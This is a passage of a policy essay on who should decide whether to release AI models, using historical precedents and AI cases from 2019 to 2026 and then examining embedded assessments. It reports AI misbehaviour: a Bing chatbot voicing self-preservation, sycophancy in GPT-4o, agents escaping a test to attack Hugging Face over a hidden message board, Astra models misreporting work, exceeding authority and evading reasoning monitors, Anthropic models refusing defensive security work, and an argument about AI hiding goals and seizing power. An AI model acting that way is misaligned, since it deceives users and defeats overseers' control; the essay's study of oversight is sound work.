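A calculation can't easily support a figure as low as three in a million, because the calculation may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose the physicists' argument had one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious mistake, and that if it did, the chance of disaster was 1%. The possibility of a mistake would then add a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, more than three times the reported threshold.

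Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, made a mistake of that kind in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but a reaction they had overlooked in one form of lithium raised it to 15 million. Fallout from the test sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The physicists did check one another's work, and Bethe readily contradicted Teller. But nobody outside the project examined the calculation before the first test in July 1945. Robert Serber, who had been at Berkeley, recalled that officials in Washington learned of the question and kept asking about it. They had to ask the people who were building the bomb. The report on the calculation remained classified until 1973, so the public, who would have died if the calculation was wrong, had no say in whether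 to take the risk.

The physicists were right that the atmosphere would not catch fire, but this is little evidence of how well they made the decision. Ignition was physically impossible, so they would have been right even if they had checked carelessly. And if the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would have survived to record a failure of self-restraint.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from two different organisms and insert the combination, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, where it would multiply. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

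In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. It covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed one such experiment himself. The committee also called for an international meeting on the hazards, which was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*.

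The roughly 140 scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists advised against a few experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, these recommendations became the model for rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH issued its first rules in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

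Over the next few years, experiments indicated that the dangers were smaller than many had feared. The weakened bacteria did not survive well outside the laboratory, and bacteria given DNA from a mouse virus were much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules several times and by the early 1980s had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake.

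The biologists couldn't have known in 1974 whether the danger was serious, though Watson may have been right that it never was. Their pause lasted about seven months, and the strict rules lasted a few years longer. That was a fairly small sacrifice for finding out, though it slowed some useful research. They started with tight limits and loosened them as the evidence came in.

Asilomar is criticised mainly for who made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) notes that members of the responsible committee were chosen for "recognized scholarly competence", a standard that gave people living next to the laboratories no claim to a place. The organisers also left biological weapons and the alteration of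 human genes off the agenda, which kept the discussion on laboratory safety, where the scientists knew most. The NIH was not a fully independent check either, because it funded the research it regulated.

An episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that the public could have contributed more. In 1976 the city council halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, few of whom had any scientific training, to study the issue. After about 100 hours of hearings and discussion, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The panel neither panicked nor simply deferred to the scientists, partly because scientists on both sides explained the evidence to it. An AI company's critics and staff could explain a model's test results to a panel in the same way.

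Self-restraint also weakened when the work had obvious commercial value. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin, and they used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work within the rules, but the breach became public only that autumn.

### When did each arrangement work?

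| Decision | Who knew most | Who had the last word | What the decision-maker stood to gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide in the United States | Grünenthal and Merrell | The FDA | Nothing from sales of the drug | The FDA never approved it, and 17 American children were affected |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers | The FAA, which left most of the checking to Boeing | No share of the profits, but a close relationship with Boeing | Two crashes killed 346 people |
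| First atomic bomb test | The project's physicists | The project's leaders and the US government | A weapon that could help win the war | The atmosphere did not ignite |
| Recombinant DNA | The biologists | The biologists, then the NIH | Discoveries and careers | No known epidemic |

Kelsey and the FAA both knew less than the companies they regulated, so a lack of inside knowledge can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. In principle, Boeing also had the same burden of proof as Merrell, because it had to show that the MAX complied with the rules. But Kelsey decided for herself whether Merrell had met that burden, while the FAA left most of that decision to Boeing's own employees. Kelsey could also see the gaps in Merrell's application, but the FAA officials who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual didn't know that Boeing had redesigned it, so they had no reason to ask for a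 new analysis.

An outside approver's independence also depends on the senior officials who can overrule its reviewers. Kelsey could hold out because her superiors supported her when Merrell's executives went over her head. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

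The biologists' restraint held up best while few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on the same funders, and nobody had a product to sell. AI companies in 2026, by contrast, are competing for customers and investors, so they look more like Merrell and Boeing, or like the San Francisco researchers racing for the insulin gene. The atomic physicists also had a rival, since they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But they were testing a clear physical claim that a colleague could refute on paper, and nobody can yet do that for the claim that an AI model will behave well.

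Four cases can't establish which arrangement is better. Even if letting scientists restrain themselves led to disaster one time in five, there would be a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing no disaster in two cases. Like the shuttle accidents, these cases are a biased sample. They leave out the thousands of drugs and aircraft parts that regulators approved without incident, and the good products they delayed without anyone noticing. Thalidomide may be the clearest warning against generalising, because the same company offered it to regulators in two neighbouring countries and only one approved it.

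## What does the record of AI release decisions show?

Outsiders have to rely on companies' own posts, former employees, journalists and a few researchers to learn how AI companies decide whether to release a model. No public commission has questioned everyone involved in such a decision, as the Rogers commission did after the Challenger accident. The available sources give a fair idea of what insiders knew, who decided and who first noticed a problem in five release decisions and one break-in between 2019 and 2026.

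### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in plausible English. OpenAI's staff feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, though they had no evidence that anyone would. The company published only a small version with 124 million weights and kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It admitted it wasn't sure this was the right decision. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

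Many researchers mocked OpenAI's decision to withhold its model over fears of misuse. Someone on Reddit's machine learning forum jokingly asked whether to do the same with a model that reads handwritten digits, a standard exercise for beginners. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing it.

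Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to study this release and later attempts to limit what researchers share. Researchers usually upload a model along with the paper about it, so that others can check the results and build on them. Shevlane compares this custom to "diplomatic immunity", because it lets a potentially hazardous machine circulate worldwide as scientific knowledge. OpenAI had broken the custom, which helps explain why its caution annoyed people as well as amusing them.

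A staged release also works only if nobody else releases an equivalent model first. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, and his version was weaker than OpenAI's. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

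When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't fully explain this, because the Brown graduates' model had been available for nearly eleven weeks. OpenAI's staff knew GPT-2 better than anyone, but that knowledge didn't let them predict what strangers would do with it.

The staged release produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. Releasing the full model therefore probably added little danger once the smaller one was public. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and nine months was a fairly short time to wait to find out.

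### GPT-4 in Bing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing it and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. But in late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tried out an early version on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the required approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board.

The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. He had heard about it from others. Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

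According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Altman and Greg Brockman had not mentioned it during the meeting.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, the chatbot had insisted to one user that the year was 2022. It had told a student who published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over the student's. It had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

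Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that it would be impossible to discover such things in the lab. That is true of some faults, but Roose found this one by talking to the chatbot for about two hours, which a paid tester could have done. In November 2022, someone had already complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was being rude, though outsiders can't tell which model it used. The Wall Street Journal also reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training.

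If that report is right, the builder advised caution and its biggest customer went ahead, much as NASA did with Thiokol's booster. Microsoft was technically an outsider, but it had a stronger interest in a quick launch than OpenAI did, since it hoped to take search traffic from Google. The consequences were mostly embarrassing, but the procedure doesn't deserve credit for that. The safety board had been bypassed, and a more dangerous model could have reached the same users in the same way.

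### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted many examples on social media over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

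OpenAI then published an account of the decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model before launch had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically identified flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said that this decision was wrong.

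The informal warning was probably overruled partly because it had no number attached. Boisjoly had the same difficulty before the Challenger launch. Executives have to explain why they overruled a failed test, but they can justify overruling a feeling by pointing to all the tests the model passed.

The user trial was also badly suited to catching this fault, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a flattering model could do at least as well as a good one. OpenAI had made the problem worse by training the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. Microsoft had a similar problem two years earlier, when it reported that users had given 71% of the new Bing's answers a thumbs-up, in the same week that the chatbot was threatening people.

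A vague warning can still be strong enough to change a decision. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers say something feels off about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After such a warning, the chance of a serious fault is

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2),

or about 14%. If flattering models pass the user trial as often as sound ones do, passing it leaves the figure at 14%. If the harm from a faulty update is ten times the benefit of launching a sound one now, the release threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The company should then launch when it has heard no complaint and wait when it has. These numbers are invented, but a company that kept a record of its testers' hunches could replace them with real ones.

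Money may also have played a part. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected to this version, and that people who got it in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. An executive whose company depends on returning users has a reason to find that result convincing.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The testers were insiders or people working closely with them, so the episode supports the view that people who know a system well can notice problems that standard tests miss. But executives heard the testers' concerns and launched anyway, so it gives much less support to leaving the decision with those executives.

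### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic started using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair such flaws before attackers got a similar model.

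According to Anthropic, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so the company's leaders used their own judgement. Outsiders could at least check the main reason for the restriction. UK AISI found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the exercise.

A limited release has its own weak points. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to the model through an outside vendor. The head start also helps only if defenders use it to repair the flaws they find.

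*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog by people who are very worried about AI, argues that holding back a model like Mythos may do more harm than good if the company keeps using it internally. The argument concerns two kinds of catastrophe, one in which an AI system seizes power for itself and one in which it seizes power for a small group of people. In both cases, the decisive step probably comes before any release, when a company lets a model automate its AI research. If that model has bad goals, it can pass them on to a more capable successor. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late, because the successor could hide its goals, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it or escape.

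Delay also widens the gap between the models insiders have and the models everyone else knows about. Politicians and the public then have less time to react to each advance, outside researchers can't study the best models, and power becomes concentrated in a few companies. *Beware delaying public deployment* doubts that giving access to selected partners brings most of the benefits of a full release. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

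The post includes several arguments for delaying public release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and keeping the public a step behind could give defenders a lasting advantage if companies had the discipline to maintain it. But if they later released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared for it than after a series of small steps. Another argument for delay is that public release lets rivals speed up their own AI research, by using the model for the work or by training on its answers. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Delaying a release might also be a first step towards slowing development itself.

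The post's argument about internal use seems stronger than its argument about Mythos. A model can do great damage to hospitals or banks without threatening a global catastrophe, and giving defenders a few months to repair software could prevent some of that damage. Nobody can know whether an early release in 2026 would have done more or less harm. The point about internal use, however, matches METR's earlier warning that an unreleased model can endanger the public.

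### The break-in at Hugging Face

That point gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The unreleased model played a key role.

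METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not know until a week later. It had the weights, the logs and every legal right to monitor the agents, but nobody on its staff noticed the attack at the time. Builders learn what their systems are doing only if someone looks, but people who argue for letting builders decide tend to assume that they already know whatever they could find out.

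Hugging Face, the victim, tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, apparently because defending a network involves much of the same work as attacking one. It then turned to an open-source Chinese model, Forlini writes. This counts somewhat in favour of wider access to capable models, since the defenders were outsiders who needed one quickly.

After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before employees could use them. OpenAI is in effect making its own release decision for internal use.

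More incidents came to light in September. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, lists breaches of an Australian health statistics site and of American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling officials about the Australian breach, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. People affected by a withheld model may therefore depend on its builder to tell them.

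### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) had broken the news earlier that day in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing.

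The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user can't easily correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

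Kobie reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Training an agent to persist makes it more useful, but can also lead it to exceed its limits. A company could reasonably balance these aims in different ways, and customers who want their work finished would push it to favor persistence.

This time OpenAI heeded the insiders' warning, to its credit. This is the clearest case so far of staff using their knowledge of a model to stop a launch. Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question, so the researchers could point to poor results as well as an impression. The summer's incidents had also shown what an agent that exceeds its authority can do.

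However, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI was right to cancel the model. The reports gave no scores for either fault. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company publishes its safety reports, covers how deployed models perform, and its list of updates includes GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The missing figures became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the two models. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

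Misreporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and leaving out a known obstacle is a form of misreporting. The newer models may have had a much milder version of this fault, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard under pressure to release something. Figures for GPT-6.1 Astra would have let anyone compare it with the newer models, and would have made it easier to rule out the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

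Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. Some people assumed that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound impressive. Jackson doubts this because many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also lost a product just before its annual developer conference. These are good reasons to think the cancellation hurt OpenAI.

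The company's restraint may have hurt it less than it seems, though. A business doesn't want an agent that lies about whether it has done the work, so the fault made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A model that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people would be a harder test of that restraint.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Its competitors might be less careful, and companies that are behind have the most to gain from ignoring a danger. Jackson wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. But a government with only that power might have approved GPT-6.1 Astra if it had run different tests, so OpenAI's researchers would still have needed some way to stop the launch.

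### Did restraint become more common?

| Case | What insiders knew | Who decided | What happened | Who noticed a problem first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Misuse was possible, but they had no evidence of it | OpenAI | Staged release over nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse by the end | Nobody found a serious one |
| GPT-4 in Bing (2022–23) | OpenAI reportedly warned against rushing | Microsoft | Erratic and hostile replies, then tighter limits | Users |
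| GPT-4o update (2025) | Some testers thought it felt off | OpenAI | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Expert testers, then users |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | It was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | Access for selected organisations | Anthropic's staff |
| Hugging Face break-in (2026) | OpenAI was unaware of it for a week | Nobody decided on a release | Agents attacked another company | Apparently Hugging Face |
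| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | It misreported its work and exceeded its authority | OpenAI | Cancelled before release | OpenAI's researchers |

Insiders foresaw trouble in several of these cases, but only some of their warnings succeeded. Six cases are too few to show how often such warnings succeed, and all six are cases that somebody wrote about. Outsiders may never learn that a company dropped a dangerous model, or ignored its researchers before releasing one, unless an employee talks or something goes wrong.

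A good outcome is weak evidence of good judgement, as with the first atomic bomb test, and the harm from an AI model can take time to show. People noticed the fault in GPT-4o within days because it affected millions of conversations, but a model that helped one person prepare an attack might look safe for months.

Companies appear to have held back more in 2026 than before. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training more than once. GPT-2 was an earlier example. Another was Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI demonstrated it in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners. Before 2026, though, the companies had rarely stopped work on their main models.

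This doesn't necessarily mean they had become more careful. Models were far more capable in 2026, so a company that had never changed its release threshold would still have withheld more of them. The companies were also releasing more models than ever, and OpenAI launched several other GPT-6 models within weeks of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A better measure of caution would be the share of dangerous models that each company held back, but only the companies have the information to calculate it.

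Outside pressure had also grown. In November 2025 seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. By the summer of 2026 the US government had also intervened in releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when technology companies were under new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

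California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, too late to have directly influenced the September decision, though the company's lawyers could surely have anticipated such a suit. This doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers were insincere. They had found real faults, and executives may have been more willing to listen because ignoring them had become riskier. If so, the restraint of 2026 depended partly on courts, officials and journalists, and it could weaken if they lost interest.

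## How can a release decision use insiders' knowledge without relying on their judgement alone?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults that its own researchers had found, and outsiders couldn't check the evidence. Under a good procedure, someone who gains less from the release would review what insiders know and report their conclusions to someone who can stop the release.

By December 2026, companies and governments had tried or proposed several ways to do at least part of this. The newest is embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee.

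| Arrangement | What the reviewer can see | Who pays | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | Mostly what executives and staff report to it | OpenAI | OpenAI | The committee |
| Testing through an interface | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | Depends on the tester | The tester, within its contract | The company |
| Embedded assessment | Some internal models, records and staff | The company or the assessor's funders | The assessor, after redactions | The company |
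| Independent audit | Internal evidence for the company's safety claims | Usually the company | The auditor, often in summary | The company |
| Voluntary government access | The model, for up to 30 days in the United States | Taxpayers | The government | Formally, the company |
| Licensing | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Taxpayers or licence fees | The regulator | The regulator |
| Protected reports by employees | Whatever the employee comes across at work | Nobody | Seldom anyone | Whoever receives the report, if they have the power |

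Employees and embedded assessors see the most, but they can't stop a release. OpenAI's committee can stop one, but it depends on others for information, as OpenAI's directors did over the GPT-4 test in Bing.

### What outside testing misses

Until 2026, outside testers mostly sent requests to a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company habits that testers can't see through an interface, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but its three days with GPT-6 Astra illustrate the problem well.

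Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by researchers at the institute GovAI, reports that the companies also answered a detailed questionnaire and that METR could publish without their approval. But with a questionnaire, the evaluator still relies on what the company chooses to write down.

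### The first assessors inside the companies

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after they found gaps in early drafts of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly view data from the relevant infrastructure. There were so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the inquiry.

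These early assessments found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about. METR's staff were in much the same position as the peers in Berg's circus study, who knew the craft but hadn't made the act. A few such people can apparently help even a company with far more staff and data.

A company that gives outsiders access may worry about leaks. METR (2026) reported two security near-misses in the spring. Attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models, and later probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

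Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site reduces this danger, because assessors can use the company's own devices and leave the data where it is. Assessors may still overhear plans that would interest a competitor, but a contract can require them to wait before joining a competitor, while many of the company's own employees could move to one directly. These measures seem to address the worry about theft well and the worry about gossip reasonably well.

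The legal risk is harder to remove. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an assessor's findings too. This is a practical concern, as California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites one takes a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids, which is a good reason to require them of every leading developer.

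### What METR can publish about Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord that month also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The update, published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms.

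EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence changed its mind.

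In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a narrower point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had examined Anthropic's private evidence before publicly questioning how the company applied its own threshold, and testing through an interface could hardly have led to that challenge.

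But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the evidence to speed up their work. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to supply the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

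METR's right to reveal that redactions exist helps only a little. In the simplest model of disclosure, an outsider who knows that evidence exists can treat a company's silence as bad news. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to hide this evidence whether it is good or bad news, so readers can infer almost nothing about the risk from its silence.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

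Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can't publish results about such models, and a model of this kind played a key part in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's.

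OpenAI also limits Apollo's contact with employees by approving in advance whom the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

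Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on interviewing employees may be the most harmful terms. Some of what engineers know has never been written down, so assessors can learn it only by asking. Interviews also reduce diffusion of responsibility, because an employee who assumed that a colleague would report a problem has to answer for themselves. If OpenAI has to approve the interview and confirm the answer, a nervous employee will probably say less. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for agreeing to the assessments voluntarily but thinks the terms fall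 well short of Altman's promise, which seems a fair judgement.

### How should an embedded assessment work?

Charnock and colleagues divide the design into seven choices: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what contract governs their work, what they publish and whom they tell about a serious problem. The paper recommends that assessors examine at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal.

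It also recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked, and it would have to publish its response. A named senior employee would be accountable for that response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

OpenAI's agreements meet some of these standards. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But six weeks or four months is much less than the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues want. They compare it with American nuclear plants, where at least two government inspectors are permanently stationed.

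Having assessors present continuously would also reduce delay, a common objection to outside review. Suppose a model would bring society 1 unit of benefit, spread evenly over six months, and a one-month review before release would lose a sixth of that benefit. If the review would prevent half of all disasters and a disaster does 99 units of harm, the review is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.34%. If a disaster does only 9 units of harm, the chance must exceed about 3.7%. Assessors who examine a model while the company is training it could find many of the same problems without delaying the launch.

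They would need to be numerous and skilled, though, and few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators may have to take staff away from testing models before release. EconoTimes reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" because there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's profits against shared rules, but an AI assessor mostly has to rely on judgement. That makes it more important for other experts to see the evidence, which Anthropic's redactions prevented.

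### Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor?

None of the new arrangements for AI includes all the changes that made pollution auditors more truthful in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent agencies, by repeating measurements |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled arrangement |
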